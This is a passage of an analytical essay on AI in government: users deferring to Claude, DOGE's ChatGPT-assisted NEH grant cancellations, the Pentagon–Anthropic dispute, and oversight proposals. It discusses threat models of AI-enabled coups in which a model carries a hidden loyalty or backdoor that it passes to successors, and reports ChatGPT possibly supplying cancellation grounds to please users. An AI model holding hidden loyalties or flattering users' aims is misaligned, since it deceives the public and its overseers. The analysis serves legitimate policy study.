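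These results give some support to the claim that models inherit an individualistic outlook, though a situation involving a grieving neighbour is very different from one in a courtroom. The experiment did not measure effects on users, so the results are not evidence of amplification.

### How often users hand over judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing what happens to users because it analyses real conversations. It covers about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and a third author, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

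One Claude model filtered out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model rated the rest for three risks: that the chatbot would distort a user's beliefs, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory; that the user would leave moral judgements to it, such as whether a partner was abusive; and that the user would let it make personal decisions or script personal messages. The ratings describe a potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what a user truly values or does next. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

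| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Moral judgement handed over | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Decisions or actions handed over | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs. About 9.5 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with about 3 per cent on law and government and almost none on software development.

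Users mostly asked for these answers and seldom objected to them. They also rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average, although ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then told it they regretted sending them.

This fits the idea of an affordance quite well, because the chatbot makes it easy to hand over a decision without pushing anyone to do it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during a chatbot's training, on 360 prompts written to draw out answers that take over the user's judgement. In this test, selecting the answers it scored highest made little difference to how often this happened, so the preference model neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor prevented it in Claude.

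In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether the models changed, the users changed, or different people began to leave ratings. The classifications are also rough. The classifying model's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale it could still confuse mild cases with moderate ones.

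The study's main limitation for Hartzog and Silbey's argument is that it covers consumers, not judges or officials at work. It also leaves out most loss of skill. Sharma and colleagues do not count someone as disempowered if she forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS, since she can still see the world accurately and act on her values. A court clerk who could no longer draft a judgment without help might not count either, although Hartzog and Silbey fear that kind of loss.

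### Which charges can be tested

The claim that AI erodes expertise is the easiest to test. A court could let half of its new clerks draft with AI for a year and then compare how well the two groups draft without it. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI, but self-reports are weaker evidence than a test of skill. Researchers have run more direct tests on students.

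Hartzog and Silbey argue that an institution loses whether an AI tool is right or wrong. People lose their skills if the tool is right and have to repair its mistakes if it is wrong. Both harms are plausible, but no result could count against the claim in that form. A fairer test would be whether these harms exceed the benefits.

Researchers can also test parts of the charge about decisions by counting how often judges depart from a tool's suggestion and checking whether the written reasons still address each side's arguments. Whether any change makes a court less legitimate depends on how the court worked before. If a judge already spent two minutes on each case and signed standard wording, a tool could do little to reduce deliberation.

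The claim that AI isolates people depends most on an idealised past. Hartzog and Silbey draw on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who found that Americans had been withdrawing from community life since the 1960s, decades before chatbots. Researchers can measure attachment to a chatbot, and Anthropic rated it as severe in about 1 in 1,200 conversations. Showing that such attachments weaken a court or a town council would take several more steps.

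Hartzog and Silbey predict that institutions will die, but they give no date or threshold, and the strength of their claim varies. In one passage they say AI does substantial harm "even in its most optimal deployments", while their conclusion is about institutions that adopt it fully and carelessly. They also call for strict rules, including bans on some uses such as facial recognition surveillance. If such rules could prevent the damage, the outcome depends on politics as well as design.

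One of their footnotes describes universities that did resist. Companies such as Lexis offered law schools cheap access to legal databases if they trained students on the companies' products, and the universities built free public databases of their own.

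## Government decisions made with chatbots in the United States and Albania

In April 2025, officials in Washington used ChatGPT to help cancel more than 1,400 humanities grants, and they later had to explain under oath, in a lawsuit, how they had chosen which ones to cancel. The public seldom sees such decisions in this much detail. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026).

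### Cancelling humanities grants with ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives and museum projects. Congress created it in 1965 and gave its chair the final say over grants. Panels of experts and agency staff assess the applications, and a council that includes 26 private citizens normally advises the chair before the decision. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90 per cent of the time. A senior official who had worked there for about two decades could recall only a couple of cancelled grants, and in the examples he gave, the recipient had broken the terms.

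Colleen McMahon, the federal judge in New York who heard the case, reconstructed what happened in 2025 from emails, spreadsheets and testimony. Her account in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) begins in January 2025, when the president ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI as high, medium, low or not applicable.

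On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's executive office, met the agency's leaders and soon took over the review. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government before or assessed a humanities project. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay" and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

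For each grant that NEH staff had rated "not applicable", Fox pasted the short description from the agency's spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to reply factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with yes or no. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

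ChatGPT answered yes for a project to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany, on the grounds that the project celebrated the architecture and culture of the period. It also answered yes for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, the digitisation of tapes of Boston Pops concerts, and a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. Fox defended the answer about the documentary under oath.

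McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and supplied them to please its users, but nobody tested this. The prompt alone could explain much of the result, since almost any project about people relates to diversity or inclusion in some way, and 120 characters leave little room to explain how weak the connection is.

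### Who decided

The NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, had the legal authority to decide which grants to cancel. He received the finished lists, but nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons in them. In an email on 1 April, he asked DOGE to spare the grants whose stated reason showed no link to DEI, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE then sent the cancellation letters from addresses outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version cites "the President's agenda" and doesn't mention DEI or ChatGPT.

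Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved fast to avoid "Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations". Slow or unwilling officials are one check on a government, and here they had almost no time to act. Fox told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no pressure and called Fox's message a pressure tactic.

ChatGPT's answers appear to have made little difference to the outcome. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 carried a DEI label and roughly 420 did not, so about nine in ten of the grants without the label were cancelled anyway. McDonald described the aim as "a clean slate". On the day they first met, Cavanaugh had sent him a spreadsheet of 1,295 "Biden Grants" and noted that the government could presumably claw back the remaining $322 million.

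ChatGPT mostly gave people a justification for a decision they had already made. It also replaced judgement about individual grants, since the government could not identify a case in which Fox disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and spared the grant. But two DOGE employees had sidelined the NEH's chair and its experts, and they could have done much the same with the keyword search. ChatGPT let them attach a reason to each of more than a thousand grants within weeks, without reading the applications.

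### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by penalising grant holders for a viewpoint, and that DOGE had no legal power to cancel the grants. She also found that DOGE had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by sorting grants by characteristics such as race, sex and religion.

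The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted all the answers. She compared the government's argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented cases in his brief. Her ruling does not bind other courts, but they could use its reasoning to reject officials' attempts to blame a chatbot.

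The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT or any other generative AI. After McMahon ordered a fuller search in December 2025, the government produced about 3,700 more documents. Fox and Cavanaugh testified the next month. McMahon had found in July 2025, before she had the additional documents or the testimony, that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. The plaintiffs later posted videos of the testimony online, and McMahon refused the government's request to stop them from spreading, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Viral DOGE Deposition Videos Can Remain Online, Judge Rules* (2026).

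The NEH has begun restoring the grants to comply with the ruling, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (June 2026). Its *Award Reinstatement Instructions* exclude awards still pending or on offer in April 2025. The government appealed on 6 July, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case page, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

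McMahon's order cancels the termination letters but does not require the government to pay immediately. It also came 13 months after the letters went out. Some scholars had arranged unpaid leave around their grants, and one lost a fellowship that depended on the money. The order does not reopen the offices and programmes that the NEH closed, because McMahon had dismissed the claims about those closures in 2025. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, explained in *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) that the plaintiffs had appealed against that dismissal and that a hearing was set for 29 May 2026.

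### Drafting transport rules with Gemini

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft, cars, railways and pipelines, planned to use Google's Gemini model to draft regulations. Unlike DOGE, which bypassed an established procedure, the department planned to use AI within one. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. The department aimed to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, a process that often takes months or years. At a staff demonstration, a presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing.

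Zerzan also told staff that the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said. Some employees objected that mistakes in safety rules could injure or kill people. By then the department had used Gemini on one aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

Such a plan is meant to fix real delays. Caputo's example is the federal limit on fine particles in the air, where the environmental regulator took three years to change one number. It processed 700,000 public comments and wrote a 200-page explanation, although the law requires only a "concise general statement".

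The plan did not change the law on making rules. An agency must normally publish its proposal, invite public comments and respond to the important ones. People whom the final rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down if the agency failed to give a reasoned explanation. But these checks come after the draft has set the definitions and exceptions, and the public can't tell which of them a lawyer chose and which came from Gemini. Comments are also a weaker check if machines write many of them, and courts review only the rules that somebody challenges.

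Under this plan, officials would still choose which rules to write, but Gemini could end up making many smaller decisions, such as which vehicles a safety rule exempts. The best way to find out would be to compare Gemini's drafts with the rules the department eventually publishes. If lawyers change little, Gemini has in effect made those decisions. The "good enough" standard makes light editing more likely, but it is only a statement of intent, so we can't tell from it how carefully the staff work.

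### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. Rama promised it would make public tenders completely free of corruption, a serious problem in Albania and an obstacle to its joining the European Union.

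Diella had started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people find services and obtain official documents. The National Agency for Information Society, which runs the state's computer systems, built Diella with Microsoft. Rama said Diella would take over decisions about tenders step by step. Reuters noted at the time that the government had given no details of how people would oversee it.

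Diella does not have the same legal status as a human minister. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so he answers for what it does. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

In December 2025, a court placed the director of the agency that built Diella under house arrest, along with her deputy, while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated them on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations do not show that Diella malfunctioned, but they do point to a weakness in Rama's promise. Officials can rig a tender before any software compares the bids, for example by requiring a feature that only one company offers. Whoever runs the software can also change the criteria it applies.

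Rama's announcement clearly changed the public description of who decides tenders, but it is not evidence that Diella has decided any. If Diella does start to score bids, it may remove some opportunities for bribery. It could also shield the people who write the specifications from scrutiny, because a losing company would hear that an incorruptible machine had turned it down. To disprove that, the company would need to see the criteria and the scores, and have a person to complain to.

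### How a later government could learn the rules

DOGE was easy to catch in one respect, because it ignored the procedure Congress had set. A more patient government might follow an agency's procedures and learn how to get abusive decisions through them. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how AI could make this easier.

The model starts from the fact that AI systems give uncertain answers. Suppose an agency uses one to check whether draft decisions comply with the law, and it rates a draft as 83 per cent likely to comply. Officials must either go ahead with the decision or not, so the agency sets a threshold for passing or flagging drafts, with rules about exceptions and written reasons. The agency then delays a flagged draft, sends it back for revision or drops it.

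The more work an agency puts through such a system, the more it has to standardise the checks. If its staff can examine 500 doubtful cases a month, for example, they can review one in ten when there are 5,000 but only one in twenty when there are 10,000. The agency then needs fixed rules for cases that people used to consider individually. Fixed rules treat similar cases alike, which helps courts and citizens spot departures. They also help officials predict what will pass the checks.

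Peterson calls the line between decisions the system passes and those it flags the "alignment surface". It matters most where the law is unclear, because a decision there can pass review and still weaken the checks on a government. Suppose an authoritarian party wins an election, inherits the system and wants to turn a regulator against its opponents. Its appointees submit a draft decision and, if the system flags it, reword it or split it into smaller steps and try again. If offices use standardised checks, what works in one office will probably work in the next. In an older bureaucracy, the appointees would have had to persuade many officials to bend the rules, and any of them might have refused or leaked the plan.

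The chance of success grows quickly with the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of passing review and being harmful enough to matter, and half of those decisions survive long enough to do their damage. Each attempt then has a 1 per cent chance of success. If the government can make 20 attempts at each of 10 points in the system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If a rule limits it to two attempts at each point, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. The percentages are invented to illustrate Peterson's formula, which assumes that success at one point does not affect the odds at another. Peterson notes that this assumption could understate the danger, since a trick that works on one AI system can sometimes work on others.

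Better records can still make matters worse. A hostile government can break the law openly and hope that nobody stops it, or it can hide abuse in the unclear parts of the law. Records and standard procedures make the first approach harder but the second easier. The next table, also with invented figures, shows an agency that reforms its procedures twice before such a government takes office.

| Stage | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Chance that hidden abuse succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
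|---|---|---|---|
| Before reform | 50% | 4% | 52% |
| After the first reform | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| After the second reform | 10% | 30% | 37% |

The first reform is clearly worthwhile. The second removes another 10 percentage points of open abuse but adds 15 points of hidden abuse, so total risk rises. Peterson argues that this reversal is likely where early reforms have already stopped the most blatant violations.

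In Peterson's model, audit records that help outsiders detect abuse always lower the risk, but standard criteria that help insiders predict approval raise it. Governments often introduce both together. He recommends keeping the records, limiting how many versions officials can test, separating the people who run the checks from those who carry out the policy, and giving citizens a quick way to overturn bad decisions.

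Governments may not build these protections in time. AI saves money soon after an agency adopts it, while independent reviewers first need legal authority, staff and a budget. A crisis can therefore push a government to automate more than is safe. Later democratic governments may reverse only part of the change, because public services will by then depend on AI.

Peterson offers a theory without data. His result assumes that clearer rules still leave plenty of unclear law to exploit, and he accepts that the danger could disappear if those rules settled disputed questions quickly enough. He expects a weaker effect where AI only gives advice or where officials can't freely see its feedback. One could test the model by checking whether, after a change of government, agencies with more automated review approve more contested decisions than similar agencies with less.

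Fox used a yes-or-no question to choose which humanities grants to target, and had no need to learn what would pass review because DOGE overruled the person responsible for it. In Peterson's terms this was open abuse, and the records helped a court stop it. The case supports the reassuring part of his argument but does not test his worry about officials learning what would pass review.

### The case for a scrutable state

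Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI could make government much easier to oversee. He calls a government "scrutable" if outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. He says American agencies have become less scrutable because difficult problems require expertise that judges, legislators and voters lack. Since the late nineteenth century, the law has responded by requiring agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information. Each requirement made particular decisions easier to review, but together they produced a mass of paperwork that is hard to understand.

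The Supreme Court has recently tried to make government simpler. In June 2026, for example, it ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, which makes it clearer whom voters should blame. Caputo agrees that accountability has eroded, but objects that this remedy makes agencies less capable just as they face harder problems. AI might avoid this trade-off by making complicated records easy to read. An agency could use it to process thousands of comments, and a court or campaign group could use it to find the assumption that a 200-page justification depends on.

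He proposes three legal rules to support this:

- Agencies would keep a file on each AI system they use in a decision, recording its purpose, its test results and any changes to it.
- If a new version of the system effectively changed the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a formal procedure again.
- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, instead of deferring to their expertise.

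The humanities case gives this argument some support. DOGE's spreadsheets preserved the project descriptions alongside ChatGPT's answers, so the plaintiffs' lawyers could examine hundreds of decisions and question McDonald under oath about the weakest ones. If two officials had skimmed the same descriptions instead, they might have left only a list of names. The kind of file Caputo wants would also have shown immediately that nobody had defined DEI for ChatGPT.

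But such a file is useful only if officials produce it, and in this case the government withheld the evidence about ChatGPT until a judge insisted. The written reasons were also a poor guide to the real ones, since about 420 grants without a DEI label lost their funding too. An AI tool that summarised those spreadsheets for the public would have explained the labels accurately but missed the wish for a clean slate, which the plaintiffs learned about from emails and testimony.

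Caputo and Peterson disagree most about audits that agencies can reuse. Caputo likes them because one evaluation of a system can support many decisions, which keeps the cost of oversight down. Peterson worries that this reuse also lets insiders take a trick that worked in one office and use it in another. Much depends on whether insiders or outsiders learn faster. Officials inside an agency get feedback on every draft, whereas a court usually sees only the final decision. If the agency had to save each rejected draft and show it to an independent inspector, outsiders could see when a government was testing the limits, without teaching insiders anything new.

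## Who can refuse an order when the state uses AI: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

DOGE overruled the humanities endowment's acting chair when he asked it to spare some grants. In early 2026 the objection came from an AI supplier instead of an official, when Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its Claude models for two purposes. In response, the government tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal agencies and every company that sells to the military.

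### Two uses Anthropic would not permit

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, military customers agreed to looser terms than the public did. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations, for example, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that kill without human involvement.

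In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

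The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. The two sides therefore disagreed less about these uses than about who should decide what was allowed. Anthropic's contract would have prohibited mass surveillance even if government lawyers considered a particular programme legal. Under the Pentagon's clause, those lawyers would first decide whether the programme was legal, and a court would consider the question only if somebody discovered the programme and sued.

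On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within days, the Defense Department formally designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government typically gives to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

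### The case for each side

The government's best argument is that elected officials should have authority over how the armed forces fight. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws, and the president and Congress are both accountable for what the military does. A company that sells missiles doesn't approve the targets. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses.

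The Pentagon also worried that a commander under attack might not have time to ask Anthropic for an exception to one of its limits. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, the company said in December that the military would have to call it in real time to get one. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

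Anthropic's best argument is that it was describing the limits of its own product, and that a buyer who dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered. The Pentagon had also worked under these terms for some time, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

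Even so, nobody elected Amodei, and voters can't remove him. A company may also refuse for bad reasons, and it can drop its principles when keeping them costs it money. A supplier with different views might refuse to help the government enforce civil rights laws. These are good reasons not to rely on companies to protect citizens from the state, but weaker reasons to punish a company for refusing, since others who check the state, such as judges, journalists and soldiers who disobey unlawful orders, are mostly unelected too.

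Anthropic was not a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, because the Pentagon could replace it, although Hegseth accused it of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Hegseth himself had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October. Anthropic's refusal caused the military some months of friction, so it was a modest threat to the government's authority and a modest protection for the public.

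### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Lin suspended the measures before her in late March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no proper chance to respond. The law Hegseth cited in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. It gave him no power to ban contractors from unrelated dealings with the company.

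The government's written justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. He dated it three days after Hegseth's announcement. When Anthropic showed that it couldn't disable Claude this way, the government argued instead that the company might supply a sabotaged new version. Yet the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin concluded that the security argument was a pretext, although she said the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude.

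On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a second designation under a 2018 procurement law by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority about whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a risk.

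The government had argued that the California ruling did not apply because the designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The judges also differed in how far they trusted the government. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models and found none, whereas the Washington majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job.

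Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, though the government has said it will appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*

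The full D.C. Circuit has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026) expects it to take up Anthropic's case too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in November, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The courts have narrowed the punishment, but refusing remains costly. Anthropic estimated that the measures Lin blocked would have reduced its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and other suppliers will have noticed. Some employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google still filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Neither court decided whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

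### A hundred officials or five

Governments have always depended on people who could refuse orders. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that soldiers and civil servants have their own duty to obey the law. They also lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have reason to fear prosecution for carrying out an unlawful order. An AI system has no fear of prosecution and no reputation to protect after government service.

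An invented example shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officials, who decide independently and would each comply with probability 0.97. The chance that all of them comply is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only five officials, each just as likely to comply as before, the chance is 0.97⁵, or about 86 per cent.

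Real officials don't decide independently, because they have the same boss, read the same news and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose that half the time all 100 follow one respected colleague, who complies with probability 0.97, and that the other half they each decide alone with the same probability of complying. Each official still complies 97 per cent of the time, but the chance that all 100 comply rises from about 5 per cent, if they always decided alone, to about 51 per cent (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.05).

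Copies of one AI model come close to the extreme case in which all of them follow the same lead. They come from the same training, so they tend to respond to the same order in the same way. If 100 copies all responded alike, they would be no more of an obstacle to an order than one copy. Their answers can still vary, because the software usually adds some randomness and each copy may be given different documents.

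| Who must carry out the order | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|
| 100 officials deciding independently | 5% |
| 100 officials who follow one colleague half the time | 51% |
| 5 officials deciding independently | 86% |
| 100 copies of one model that respond alike | 97% |

Copies of an AI model can also refuse together. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. A hundred human scientists would probably not have refused the same questions, and nobody could have changed all their minds with one technical fix.

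In principle, a model could protect people better than a large staff does. To match 100 independent officials, it would have to refuse the unlawful order about 95 per cent of the time. But officials can reword a refused order and try again, as in Peterson's model of automated review. A copy of a model often starts the next session with no memory of having refused, whereas a person remembers and may tell a journalist.

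The calculation assumes that a single refusal stops the order, which is often untrue. If the government could replace up to nine refusers with people who complied, the order to 100 independent officials would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Relying on many officials protects the public only when those who refuse are hard to replace, or when their refusal alerts a court, the press or other staff. Even before AI replaces most officials, it could weaken this protection by giving the government a substitute for anyone who resigns.

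### Coups with fewer accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to the seizure of power. People who plan a coup have usually needed soldiers to act and officials to obey them afterwards, or at least to stand aside. The paper argues that advanced AI could remove much of this need.

One danger is that a head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader rather than to the law. The formal chain of command would stay the same, but nobody in it could refuse an order. Another danger is that someone, for example at an AI company, might build a hidden loyalty into a model before the armed forces or ministries adopt it. If that model then helped to design its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to systems far better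 than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons, leaving courts and legislatures unable to keep up with them.

This is a forecast, since nobody has yet carried out a coup by these means. The argument about soldiers depends on machines that can hold a capital city without many people. Leaders have also dismantled democracies without AI, by promoting loyal officials and dismissing the rest. AI would make this faster and harder to resist. The concern about civil servants is more immediate, because AI already does office work.

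The argument gives some support to both sides in the Pentagon dispute. A government that insists on AI with no outside limits is asking for one of the conditions the authors fear. But they also worry about companies, and Michael warned in his memo of "hidden biases or backdoors" in Claude. He offered no evidence of any, but a company that can train a model to refuse certain orders could also train it to serve the company. Anthropic's good intentions would not solve this, because the next supplier might not share them.

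### Surveillance that democracies already use

A government can misuse AI without a coup. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems that states use to watch, assess or target people. It covers Flock Safety's number-plate readers in the United States, police vans with live facial recognition in Britain, and SlimmeCheck, a Dutch system for checking welfare applications. It also covers a Chinese policing platform, Russia's Sfera facial recognition system, and Israel's Lavender, which marks people as possible military targets. The paper follows each system from the idea through purchase, testing and use to its current state.

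The researchers expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ significantly between democracies and autocracies. Instead they found them in both, in varying combinations:

- Governments reused data collected for administration to police people or punish them politically.
- Gaps in regulation left misuse undeterred.
- Staff ignored the procedures that were supposed to give humans oversight.
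- Some systems encoded traits that identified members of vulnerable groups.

Centralised systems run by security agencies often escaped formal oversight. Splitting a system among many organisations spread responsibility so widely that it was also hard to hold anyone to account.

Sania and colleagues call practices "authoritarian" if they weaken accountability or expand coercion, whatever the type of government, so their study doesn't show that Britain or the Netherlands is becoming an autocracy. They picked systems that were already well documented in English, and many of their sources were investigations of alleged abuses. The six cases can show that these practices occur in democracies, but not how common they are. A welfare check and a military targeting system also differ greatly in the harm they can do.

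The findings make it harder to rely on Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal, because a rule protects people only if it covers what the system does and staff follow it. The finding about ignored procedures is also a warning about autonomous weapons, since a person who approves every target the software suggests adds little control.

### AI that follows the law

One proposed safeguard is "law-following AI", systems designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means even when an official gives the instruction. Such systems would restore part of the check on illegal orders that is lost when the state replaces people who have sworn to uphold the constitution. They could work fairly well against blatant abuses, such as an order to arrest the members of a parliament before a vote.

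An AI that refuses illegal orders would be a weaker safeguard where each step is legal. LawAI gives the example of a system that combines purchased data, public camera footage and mortgage applications, finds thousands of unnoticed crimes and recommends which ones to prosecute. A government could use it against political opponents and ignore allies. Defendants rarely prove that prosecutors chose them for political reasons, and an AI that checked only whether each search was lawful would not stop the abuse. This concern is close to Amodei's objection about surveillance.

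Someone also has to decide how the model interprets the law. If it accepts whatever the president's lawyers conclude, it will rarely refuse the president. If it follows its developer's interpretation instead, an unelected company is again deciding what the government may do. A court could settle some questions in advance, but officials often need an answer before anyone has brought a case.

The September ruling may make it risky for a supplier to build in such refusals on its own initiative. The majority accepted the fear that Anthropic might redesign Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised, and a law-following model could block such work whenever its interpretation of the law differed from that of the Pentagon's lawyers. Suppliers would face much less risk if Congress required them to build in these refusals.

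### Asking Congress first

LawAI proposes that Congress approve the most dangerous government uses of AI before they begin, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. If one system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of the department's head. Congress would list protected areas, such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home, and ban AI in them by default. Testing and simpler systems made for narrow tasks would remain legal.

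To deploy anything else in those areas, the president would have to send Congress a description of the system, its test results and safeguards, and who could use it. Congress could demand changes before passing an ordinary law to permit that particular system. Officials who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties. A new research office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, would help members understand what they were approving.

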